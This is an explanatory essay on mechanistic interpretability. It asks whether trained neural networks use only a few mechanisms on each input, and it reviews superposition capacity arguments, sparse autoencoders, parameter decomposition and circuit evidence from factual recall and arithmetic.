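# Do trained neural networks use only a few mechanisms on each input?

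## What it means for few mechanisms to act on an input

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. People design the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps by looking inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

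A large trained network has presumably learned thousands of separate mechanisms. One might close brackets in computer code, and another might supply the capital of France. Many of the field's methods assume per-input sparsity, meaning that only a small share of these mechanisms affects the output on any one input. If this is true, a person can explain a single output by studying a few parts and ignoring the rest. Otherwise, a short explanation leaves out mechanisms that affected the output.

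### Weights, activations and features

Most of the evidence comes from language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token's position, it keeps a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The numbers it computes for a particular text are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same once training ends. Asking what acts on an input therefore means asking which parts of the weights make a difference, given that input's activations.

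Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called feed-forward) block handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by another matrix to return the list to its original length. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. If the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, each neuron is either active or silent.

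The attention block and the MLP block each add their output to a running sum, the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream after a layer as the stream before it plus the attention output plus the MLP output. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can delete one term and let the rest of the network run. For a sense of scale, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small language model that has a residual stream 768 numbers wide and four layers, each with six attention heads and 3,072 neurons.

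A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", usually as a direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activations as a sum in which each feature's direction is multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, the network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions or neurons. This causes some interference, since a feature that is present also looks like a faint trace of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Interference stays low when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together and a function such as ReLU can remove faint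 traces. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add to the definition the condition that some decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Superposition may also explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated features, and such neurons are doubtful units for counting mechanisms.

### When a mechanism acts

A mechanism is a part of the network's learned computation that does one job and that can, in principle, be in use on one input and idle on another. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) describe a thought experiment. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism, perhaps spread over many neurons in several layers. When the network uses this fact on an input, changing the weights involved would change the output. On all other inputs, setting that part of the weights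 to zero should make no difference. Whether real networks contain mechanisms this tidy is a separate question, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the example depends on accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

Ablation means removing a part of the network to see what changes, and the result depends on how the part is removed. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, zero ablation removes both the average contribution and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text. It may seem to act on every input under zero ablation, but mean ablation leaves its output unchanged and so counts it as acting on none.

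A part can also respond strongly to an input without mattering to the output, because later parts suppress its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish how strongly a component interacts with the activations from its causal importance, a score from 0 to 1 based on how far one can ablate it on that input before the output changes. For per-input sparsity, a part acts on an input if it affects the output. This definition needs a tolerance, since in a network full of small interferences almost every part changes the output very slightly.

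### Total number, L0 and density

Once a tolerance is fixed, one can make a table with a row for each input, a column for each mechanism, and a tick wherever a mechanism acts on an input. The number of columns, N, is the total number of mechanisms. The number of ticks in a row is that input's L0, the number of mechanisms that act on it. A mechanism's density is the share of rows with a tick in its column. Per-input sparsity means that L0 is small compared with N on typical inputs, not just easy ones.

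The average L0 always equals the sum of the densities:

average L0 = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N

The average L0 equals the sum of the densities because counting the ticks row by row gives the same total as counting them column by column. Dividing the row-by-row count by the number of rows gives the average L0, and dividing the column-by-column count by the same number gives the sum of the densities. This holds even if the mechanisms don't act independently of each other.

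Suppose a network has 10,000 mechanisms, of which 9,950 each act on 1% of inputs and 50 each act on half of all inputs. On average, 99.5 of the rare mechanisms (9,950 × 0.01) and 25 of the common ones (50 × 0.5) act on an input. The average L0 is therefore 124.5, or about 1.2% of all mechanisms, which is sparse by most standards. Yet the 50 common mechanisms, only 0.5% of the total, account for a fifth of that average. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a unit dense when it is active more than 10% of the time. By that threshold, a network can be sparse on average and still rely heavily on a few dense mechanisms.

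The average L0 can be low even if nearly every mechanism acts on some inputs. Suppose that the 9,950 rare mechanisms all act on the same 1% of inputs. The average is still 124.5, but the claim is false for those inputs. Densities alone don't cap the number of mechanisms that act at once. Shi and colleagues use separate symbols for the probability that a feature is active and for a hard cap on how many are active at once.

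Whether the share of active mechanisms is small also depends on the total they are compared with. Bushnaq and colleagues report that an average of 205 components are active at each token position. They provided 38,912 slots for components, of which 9,972 ended up in real use. The active components are 2.1% of those in use, but 0.5% of the slots. A method can therefore make the same network look sparser by including unused components in the total.

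### Other kinds of sparsity

Using few mechanisms on each input is different from having few nonzero weights. Weight sparsity describes how many connections exist, and a network with few connections might use all of them on every input. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which, at the extreme, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and they separately limited activations to one nonzero in four. Conversely, almost all the weights in a mixture-of-experts model are nonzero, but a router sends each token to only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. In the Qwen model examined in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025), each token goes to 8 of 128 experts.

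Activation sparsity, meaning that most neurons are inactive on a given input, comes closer. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU model with 5,632 neurons in each MLP block and found that 911 of them were active on average. Adding a mild penalty on activity during training reduced that number to below 30 with almost no loss of performance. However, the number of active neurons doesn't determine the number of active mechanisms, because one neuron may serve several mechanisms in superposition and one mechanism may need many neurons. Most current language models also replace ReLU with smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore ask how many activations can be set to zero while keeping at least 99% of the model's performance. The result depends on how much performance loss one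 accepts.

Per-input sparsity also differs from pruning, the permanent removal of weights to make a model smaller. Kim, Lee and Do (2026), in *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference*, write static pruning as multiplying the weights by a fixed mask of zeros and ones, and dynamic pruning as multiplying them by a mask that depends on the input. Only dynamic pruning resembles per-input sparsity. In the invented network above, each rare mechanism is inactive on 99% of inputs, but deleting it would damage performance on the other 1%. Such a network could be extremely sparse on each input and still contain nothing that one could safely prune. Kim and colleagues likewise note that in real models, a fixed mask may remove weights that are critical in particular contexts. Conversely, a network might have so many unnecessary weights that static pruning could remove half of the network,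 yet use all the remaining weights on every input.

### Where the assumption enters

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, in the hope of finding its features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes the standard method. An encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a function such as ReLU, which gives a long list of numbers, the latents, most of them zero. A decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one learned direction per latent, each scaled by that latent's value, plus a constant vector. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on activity, which in the simplest version is the sum of the latents' absolute values. The TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents, so the experimenter chooses the L0 in advance.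 With more latents than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild the same vector, and the sparsity requirement selects one with few active latents whether or not the network itself works with few features. By the identity above, a penalty on L0 is also a penalty on the sum of the densities, so a latent active on half of all tokens adds fifty times as much to the penalty as one active on 1%.

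Circuit researchers look for the subset of a network's parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph. They test its faithfulness by mean-ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's original preference for the right answer survives, on a scale from 0 (everything ablated) to 1 (the intact model). Gao and colleagues learn an on-off switch for each part by minimizing the sum of the task error and the circuit's size. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes two definitions of a smallest circuit. Under the first, removing any set of the circuit's parts makes it unfaithful. Under the second, no faithful circuit has fewer parts. A network may have several circuits that meet the first definition, of different sizes. A circuit usually covers a whole task, so it has to include every part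 that any of the task's inputs requires.

Parameter decomposition applies the idea to a network's weights, splitting them into a sum of components so that only a few are needed on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. They argue that otherwise networks would not be modular and nobody could break them into separate working parts. That is a good reason to want the assumption to be true, but it is not evidence for it. These methods share a minimality prior, a built-in preference for explanations that use as few parts as possible on each input.

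### Three views

Some researchers think the preference matches how trained networks work, in that few mechanisms act on each input. They argue that the known ways of fitting more computations into a layer than it has neurons work only if few of those computations are in use at once.

A second view is that many mechanisms act together. Alex Gibson, in *Minimizing components used per input ≠ Minimizing number of global components*, sees no reason to expect only a few mechanisms to act on any given input, and suggests that a model may combine hundreds of features to produce one output. Gibson compares this to an operating system, which may need thousands of its parts for a single task but which people still understand because the total number of parts is manageable. Minimizing the number of parts used on each input is a different goal from minimizing the total number of parts, and a method that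 pursues one can fail to achieve the other.

On the third view, there is no single count, because the number depends on the units and the accuracy required. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, report that a small subgraph can reproduce a model's most likely next tokens, but that matching the full range of its predictions takes progressively larger subgraphs. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same model is sparse if one wants to reproduce only its top predictions and the other wants the whole distribution.

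These views differ on several questions. Do real networks compute more things than they have neurons, so that the argument from superposition applies to them? Are the right units neurons, latents, attention heads or pieces of the weights? How large a change in the output shows that a part was in use? Must the output be preserved when idle parts are removed one at a time, all together, or in any combination? When a method with a minimality prior reports a low L0, how much of that sparsity is due to the network and how much to the prior?

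## The view that few mechanisms act on each input

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses only a few mechanisms on each input, and the case for this view starts with their argument from modularity. If a network used every mechanism on every input, it would have no parts that do different things on different inputs, so a researcher would have nothing to separate.

### Modularity

Lee Sharkey, who worked on that paper and the earlier one by Braun and colleagues, gave a more concrete version in an interview with Daniel Filan (2025) on episode 41 of the podcast AXRP. If every ReLU neuron in a three-layer network were active on every input, the network would apply three linear transformations in a row, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. These are equivalent to a single transformation that is the same for every input, so "you might as well just use one linear transformation".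 Sharkey said neural networks are interesting because they can apply different transformations to different inputs.

This shows that something has to change from one input to the next, but not that most of the network has to be idle. In another of Sharkey's examples, a network has six components, three of which handle one half of the data while the other three handle the other half. The network is perfectly modular, since it amounts to two separate networks that share a set of weights, but it isn't sparse, because half of its mechanisms act on any given input.

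Bushnaq and colleagues also explain how weights can go unused on an input. The activations may have no component in the direction that the weights read from. A neuron multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so a neuron with weights (1, −1) that receives activations (3, 3) gets 3 − 3 = 0, and its nonzero weights contribute nothing. Alternatively, the weights may feed a silent neuron. If a ReLU neuron's total input is −0.3, its output is zero, and multiplying that output by the next layer's weights also gives zero.

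Both cases are less clear-cut when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. An activation vector is then rarely exactly orthogonal to all the directions that an input doesn't need, so most of the unneeded weights still contribute a small amount. A neuron may also be inactive because of its weights. If its bias is +1, one incoming weight contributes −1.3 and the others contribute nothing, deleting that weight would activate the neuron, so the weight matters on this input even though the neuron's output is zero.

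Parts can also be distinct even if they are always active together. Filan gave the example of a car's steering wheel and speedometer, which most people would call different parts, though both are in use whenever the car moves. He worried that a method that minimizes the number of active parts would merge them. Sharkey replied that the answer depends on which function one wants to explain. The brakes are easy to separate from the engine, because removing them changes nothing until the driver needs to stop. If the speedometer has no effect on getting from A to B, one can remove it too. They agreed that telling mechanisms apart requires a range of inputs that includes some on which the mechanisms behave differently.

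That requirement is much weaker than per-input sparsity. It fits the weaker claim that Bushnaq and colleagues give in parentheses, that a network at least doesn't use all its mechanisms equally. The modularity argument gives no reason to expect that 1% of mechanisms act on an input rather than 50%.

### Most knowledge is irrelevant to most text

A better reason to expect few mechanisms to act on each input is that the data rarely call for any particular piece of knowledge. *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where several of Bushnaq's co-authors work, extends the blue-sky example to other knowledge, such as the capital of France. If a prompt doesn't call for a piece of knowledge, removing it from the weights shouldn't hurt the model's performance. Goodfire expects this because language models "contain a vast amount of unrelated complexity". In 2022, Elhage and colleagues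 made a similar observation about features, noting that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King and most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head.

A model can learn far more facts than matter to any one token. Suppose it has learned 100,000 facts, and each one matters to one token in 10,000. Average L0 equals the sum of the densities, so on average ten facts matter to a token, or 0.01% of the total.

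Few mechanisms can act on an input even if many run on it. A mechanism that checks for France, for example, may have to run on every token to identify which facts are relevant. If the check finds nothing and outputs zero, removing it leaves the model's output unchanged, so it does not count as acting on that input. It would count only if its negative result made a difference, for instance by suppressing another part of the model.

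The argument works best for specialised knowledge. It barely applies to grammar or to keeping track of position in a sentence, which matter to a large share of tokens. It is also based on the content of text, and a network need not divide its work the way a person would divide that content into subjects. A model might use one general mechanism to look up every country's capital, and that mechanism would act far more often than one for France alone. It might also spread each fact so widely across its weights that no part of them belongs to any one fact. Rare topics therefore make rarely used mechanisms possible, but do not show that training produces them.

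### Storing more features than dimensions

The capacity argument tries to show that a network gains something from using each mechanism rarely. It builds on a result about how networks store features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features, then reconstruct the list using a ReLU. One network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

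The simplest case, two features in one dimension, shows why it matters that features are rarely present. Suppose the network stores feature A as +1 and feature B as −1. If only A is present, the stored number is 1. To read B, the network flips the sign and applies ReLU, which turns −1 into 0, correctly indicating that B is absent. If both features are present, they cancel out and the network recovers neither.

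Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. Sharing the dimension then gives an average squared error of 2p², because both values are wrong whenever both features are present. Using the dimension only for A and always predicting the average for B gives an error of p(1 − p). Sharing is therefore better when p is below one third. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.09 without it, while at p = 0.5, it is 0.5 with sharing and 0.25 without it.

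*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) has since proved how many features can be active at once in a simplified version of this model, in which each feature is either on or off. If the active features are chosen at random, the network can identify them as long as there are fewer than roughly the number of dimensions divided by the logarithm of the total number of features. If it has to identify every possible combination, the limit falls to about the square root of the number of dimensions, even with the directions spread as evenly as possible. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, the limits are about 700 for a random selection and 100 in the worst case, ignoring constant factors.

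According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a layer can store an enormous number of features if few are active at once. The number it can store then grows exponentially with the ratio of dimensions to active features, so halving the number of active features roughly squares it.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the simulated network, each feature has its own neuron, and few neurons are active at once. The researchers also warned that it was very unclear how much of their findings in toy models would carry over to real networks.

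### Running many circuits in one network

Storing a feature is easier than computing with it. The capacity argument applies to mechanisms only if it covers whole computations that run through several layers, with each layer using the previous one's results.

Take T circuits, each a small MLP with d neurons in every layer, and a large MLP with D neurons in every layer. Each circuit plays the part of one mechanism. With neurons of their own, D/d circuits would fit. Can the large network run more than that if at most z of them are active on any one input? Bushnaq and Mendel's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) concluded that it can, and that the limit depends on how many weights the circuits have in total, not on how many neurons. A note added in August 2025 acknowledges that some of the mathematics was wrong, though it leaves the broad conclusions standing. In the original scheme, errors grew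 too quickly from layer to layer. A revised construction fixes this under the following assumptions:

- At most z circuits are active on an input, and z is much smaller than D/d.
- Every neuron of an inactive circuit outputs zero.
- A small amount of noise doesn't switch an inactive circuit on.
- An active circuit doesn't amplify the noise it receives.
- The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

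The limit on z is the sparsity claim. The two conditions on noise are essential, but the condition on correlations mostly simplifies the algebra.

The large network copies each circuit neuron onto S of its own neurons and recovers the value by averaging the copies. Neurons in the same circuit never share a neuron of the large network, because they tend to be active together. Neurons from two different circuits share at most one. Suppose the large network has D = 10,000 neurons per layer and contains T = 10,000 circuits, each with d = 10 neurons per layer, and that S = 5. The circuits then have 100,000 neurons per layer in total, which makes 500,000 copies, so each neuron of the large network holds copies from 50 circuits. The large network's weight matrix is a sum of T pieces, one per circuit. Each piece reads its circuit's values from the previous layer, applies the circuit's weights and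 writes the results to that circuit's copies in the next layer.

Circuits interfere because they share neurons. When an active circuit writes a value, an inactive circuit that shares one of its neurons picks up 1/S of that value. For any one circuit neuron, the chance of such an overlap is about S²d/D and the resulting squared error is 1/S², so each active circuit adds an average squared error of about d/D. With z active circuits, an inactive one therefore reads a false value of about √(zd/D). For z = 10 in the example, that is a tenth of the true signal.

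In the next layer, the inactive circuit's weights process this false value and write the result to the circuit's own neurons. Most of these neurons are otherwise silent, and ReLU sets the small result to zero. But a few of them also serve an active circuit, which keeps them switched on, so there the false value gets through and mixes with the active circuit's signal. All the inactive circuits can contribute to this, because a circuit's weights remain in the network even when the circuit is inactive. Each of about T circuits carries a squared error of zd/D and passes on a fraction d/D of it. The total is T × (zd/D) × (d/D), so the typical error on an active circuit is

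√(zTd²/D²)

This error first appears in layer 2. One can place the inputs so that every circuit starts with exactly the right values. Inactive circuits then have no false values in layer 1 to pass on, and the only error there is the smaller one from direct overlap between active circuits. From layer 2 onwards, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of layers. In the example, the error is about 0.32 of the signal in layer 2 and 0.63 in layer 5. Without silent neurons to filter it, the error would be multiplied by √(Td/D) at every layer, here by more than three, and would soon exceed the signal. A toy network with a single computing layer never has this error, so it doesn't need to learn to avoid it.

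Even when the average error is small, the error can be large for some combinations of active circuits. There are roughly Tᶻ ways to choose which z of the T circuits are active, and the largest of that many random errors is about √(z log T) times the typical one. For every circuit to work on every input, √(z²Td² log T/D²) must therefore be small, which limits the number of circuits to about D²/(z²d²), up to logarithms. If only the average error matters, the limit is about D²/(zd²).

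For D = 10,000 and d = 10, a thousand circuits would fit with neurons of their own. Ignoring logarithms, the two formulas give these limits:

| Circuits active at once (z) | Limit from average error | Limit from worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 32 | about 31,000 | about 1,000 (no gain) |
| 100 | 10,000 | no gain |
| 500 | 2,000 | no gain |
| 1,000 | 1,000 (no gain) | no gain |

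If every circuit has to work on every input, sharing neurons stops helping once about 32 circuits are active. If occasional failures are acceptable, it helps until the number of active circuits, z, approaches 1,000, although the derivation assumes that z is well below 1,000.

These limits mark the point at which the error is as large as the signal, so practical networks would have to stay well below them. Researchers built such a network by hand, with 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of width 4. That is a little over twice the 250 circuits that would fit separately, while the worst-case formula would have allowed 62,500. With one circuit active at a time, the average circuit did better than a trivial guess for only the first four of five computing steps.

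### Logic gates in superposition

Two other groups reached similar conclusions by studying networks that compute logical ANDs, which output 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that must compute the AND of every pair of features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. The paper instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron fires if at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons connected to two particular features then shows whether both are present. If they are, all of these neurons fire. Otherwise, a neuron fires only when enough other features in its subset are present, which is unusual when features are sparse.

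Hänni and colleagues stack such layers by inserting an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. A network of width n can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about n^1.5, but only if very few features are active at once. If at most s features are active in each layer, imitating a circuit of width m takes about m^(2/3) × s² neurons per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 neurons per layer and two active features, the imitated circuit can be 125,000 gates wide. With ten active features, it can be only 1,000 gates wide, fewer than the network could handle by giving each gate its own neuron.

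Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents all the pairwise ANDs, so that a weighted sum of its neurons can compute any one of them. This makes it more plausible that training could find such a solution. It also means that researchers may detect features in a network's activations that the network never uses, so finding many features is weak evidence that the network has equally many mechanisms.

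Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, came closer to the theoretical limit. Their network computes a chosen list of ANDs with a number of neurons that grows only slightly faster than the square root of the list's length. It sends both inputs of each gate to the same random set of neurons and subtracts 1, so that only gates with both inputs present leave a positive value. It then spreads out and removes the noise. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher capacity to this noise removal. Adler and Shavit's network applies a threshold after each stage, whereas Hänni and colleagues work with approximate values.

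Adler and Shavit also proved that no network can do much better. If one design has to handle any list of ANDs by changing only its weights, different lists need different weights, so the weights have to contain enough information to identify the list. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, a layer of n neurons, with its n² weights, can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 10,000 neurons, this is around ten million, ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network computes. The circuit construction supports this conclusion, since T circuits with d² weights per layer have to fit into a network with D² weights per layer.

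Capacity for computation therefore grows roughly with the square of a layer's width, while capacity for storage can grow exponentially. *The Ball and the Box* notes, however, that reading an AND off stored features in a single step requires no more capacity than recovering the features. The tighter limits apply when a network has to put its results back into a crowded layer for later layers to use.

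### What the capacity argument establishes

All three constructions imply that a network running far more independent circuits than would fit separately must keep few of them active. Under the average-error formula, a network running g times as many circuits as would fit separately can have at most 1/g² of them active at once. That limit is 0.01% for a hundred times as many circuits, 1% for ten times as many, and 25% for twice as many. A network that packs in only a few extra mechanisms could therefore have a large share of them active. If every circuit has to work correctly on every input, however, the 25% limit in the example falls to about 1%.

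The constructions assume sparsity, so they don't show that it is unavoidable. The circuit construction assumes a small z, Hänni and colleagues limit the number of active features, and Adler and Shavit assume that this number stays constant as the network grows. Adler and Shavit can extend their network to v active inputs, but the resources required then include a factor of v × 2ᵛ, which is 8 for two active inputs and 10,240 for ten. Their method therefore handles dense inputs poorly, but other methods may not. They also prove an upper limit on the total number of features a network can compute. This doesn't show that sparsity is unavoidable either, because the limit applies however many features are active at once, and already holds when only two inputs are active.

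The closest thing to a proof that dense inputs rule out superposition is a remark by Adler and Shavit about a single layer. They point out that if such a layer could compute a list of ANDs with substantially fewer neurons than gates, on inputs of any density, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. That conjecture concerns how quickly a computer can find two vectors at right angles in a large collection. It is unproved, and the remark is about layers that must be right on every input, whereas trained networks make mistakes.

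The limits may also not apply to real networks, because their mechanisms may not be independent. A model could use the same neurons to name the capital of France and the city with the Eiffel Tower, since both are Paris. Shi and colleagues note that Adler and Shavit's bound applies to a design that can handle every list in a large family, and leaves open whether more specialised computations face the same limit. A network trained on one kind of data only has to compute the functions needed for that data, and those may have much in common.

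Counting active neurons doesn't test the argument directly either, because a network could have many active neurons but few active circuits. In the construction, each circuit uses a small share of the neurons, and most neurons are silent on any one input. Silent neurons filter out noise, but active neurons can too. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0 and above 1, so it removes small errors around x = 2, where both of its neurons are active.

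Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. Trained toy networks don't always follow the sparse constructions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in networks trained on a version of the pairwise-AND task. Whether the capacity argument applies to a language model depends on how many independent mechanisms the model has compared with the capacity of its layers. If each mechanism could have its own neurons, the model could run them all at once without interference, and limited capacity would not be a reason for any of them to stay idle.

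## The view that many mechanisms act at once

Alex Gibson's case for this view starts from the minimality prior, the preference for short explanations that many interpretability methods share. Gibson accepts that this prior suits someone who wants a short explanation of a single output. But ordinary training rewards accurate predictions and does not directly favour outputs that are short to explain. If many features combined to produce an output, a faithful explanation has to include them all, however long it becomes.

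### Fewer parts per input or fewer parts in all

Keeping the list of mechanisms short can conflict with keeping few of them active on each input. Suppose a network has 20 mechanisms, each active on a random half of all inputs. Listing them takes 20 entries, and 10 are active on an average input. A method that minimizes only the number of active entries can lower that average, without any change to the network, by merging mechanisms into pairs. Each pair needs three entries (the first mechanism alone, the second alone, and both together), so the list grows to 30 entries while the average number active falls to 7.5. Merging all 20 mechanisms leaves at most one active entry per input, but the list then needs over a million entries, one for each combination.

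Nobody could study a separate feature for every combination, so Gibson would rather keep the total number of parts small and accept that many of them act together. The comparison with an operating system is meant to show that this is manageable, because programmers can learn the parts once and then see each task as a new combination of them.

The comparison with an operating system shows that a system can be dense and still intelligible, but it is a weaker guide to what networks are like. Engineers wrote the operating system in separate, named parts, whereas nobody knows whether a large model's full list of parts is short enough to learn. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues has 9,972 components in use for a four-layer model. An operating system can also run many of its parts one after another and keep their data in separate places. A transformer has only a few dozen layers, so thousands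 of parts would have to run in parallel and write to the same residual stream, where they can interfere.

A commenter on Gibson's post replied with the capacity argument, but neither side has much evidence about real models. That argument applies only if a model computes more things than it has neurons, and it covers only the methods people have found so far. Gibson points out that no one has shown that a forward pass is sparse, but that doesn't mean it is dense.

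The two may also disagree less than they seem to. If a model has 100,000 mechanisms and uses 500 of them on an input, the explanation is long, as Gibson expects, but only 0.5% of the mechanisms act. If the model has 2,000 mechanisms, the same 500 are a quarter of the total, and per-input sparsity is false. Gibson's picture contradicts per-input sparsity only if the total is fairly small, as it is in the operating-system comparison. Evidence for Gibson's picture would have to show both that many mechanisms act on an input and that they are a large share of the model's total.

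### Many mechanisms or one mechanism in many neurons

Many of the studies that seem to support Gibson count neurons, attention heads or layers, but a single mechanism could occupy many of these. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, give criteria that help distinguish one widespread mechanism from several separate ones. They call a model's method additive if several components each push directly towards the right answer, the components differ in what else they promote (which excludes identical copies), and their sum favours the right answer even where one component alone would not.

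Their example is a network that computes whether a whole number is divisible by six. It could memorize the answers. Alternatively, one circuit could add 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, and another could add 1 if it is divisible by three, with a constant 1.5 subtracted from the total. For 12, the score is 0.5, so the answer is yes. For 4 and 9, it is −0.5, and for 7, it is −1.5, so the answer is no.

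The additive network uses two mechanisms on the input 12, and removing either one changes the answer. A network that memorized the answers might spread its memory over a thousand neurons. Removing any of them might do some damage, but all thousand would be doing one job. Only evidence that several mechanisms act on the same input counts against per-input sparsity, and two is still a small number.

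### Recalling a fact

Chughtai and colleagues looked for additive methods in factual recall, mainly in the language model Pythia-2.8b. A typical prompt was "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A transformer's scores for the next token are, apart from a scaling factor, a sum of contributions from all its heads and MLP blocks, so the researchers could calculate how much each component added to the score of each possible answer. They also split each head's contribution by the earlier words it came from.

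They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads read from "country of" and promote many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- The MLP blocks at the last position also promote many countries, without favouring the right one.

Italy wins because it receives support from all of them. Most of these mechanisms can't do the task alone.

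Subject heads also promote facts that the question doesn't call for. When a prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, a head still adds to the score for "basketball". This weakens the argument that most mechanisms must be idle because most knowledge is irrelevant to most text, since irrelevant knowledge can still change the scores. The added score usually doesn't change the top answer, so whether the head counts as acting depends on the tolerance.

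These are different mechanisms working together, which is the kind of evidence Gibson needs. However, Chughtai and colleagues describe only four kinds of mechanism, and in their charts a few heads account for most of the effect. They treated the MLP blocks as a single unit and suspected that individual neurons are much more specialized, so the true number could be far higher. Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten.

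They also explained why earlier circuit studies may have found too few mechanisms. In one well-known study from 2022, a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The researchers measured the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Any mechanism that raises both scores equally cancels out of that difference, so the measure misses the mechanisms that lead the model to predict a name at all. Such a narrow measure gives a small circuit even if many other mechanisms helped produce the output.

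### Adding two numbers

Arithmetic provides a cleaner test, because researchers can try every combination of inputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B. They ranked neurons by how much the answer changed when they replaced a neuron's value with the one it had on a different problem. The top 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers, about 1.5% of each layer, were enough to get most problems right.

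Most of these neurons follow simple rules. On 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to different features, such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make that score the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the top neurons to rules of this kind. They counted a match when the problems that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the rule predicted.

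To test whether the rules work together, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. They say it didn't fall further because neurons don't always fire on problems that fit their rule, and because other rules still support the right answer.

Among the older studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that many distinct mechanisms act on one input. But the 1.5% of neurons covers all the problems for one operation, and a single problem presumably needs fewer. The finding therefore supports Gibson's view of how long the explanation must be, but the opposing view of how much of the network is used.

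The 1.5% may be too low, because Nikankin and colleagues replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages over arithmetic problems (mean ablation). This preserves the effect of any mechanism that does the same thing on every such problem, perhaps making the model output a number, so the 1.5% doesn't include it.

A few months later, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) described addition as a single algorithm. The researchers tested two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its positions on four circles, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks, and on a straight line for its size. On the circle with ten marks, 6 and 16 share a position because they have the same last digit. Adding 8 means moving eight marks around the circle,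 which takes 6 to 4, the last digit of 14. Each circle needs two coordinates and the line needs one, so nine coordinates describe the whole arrangement, which the researchers call a generalized helix.

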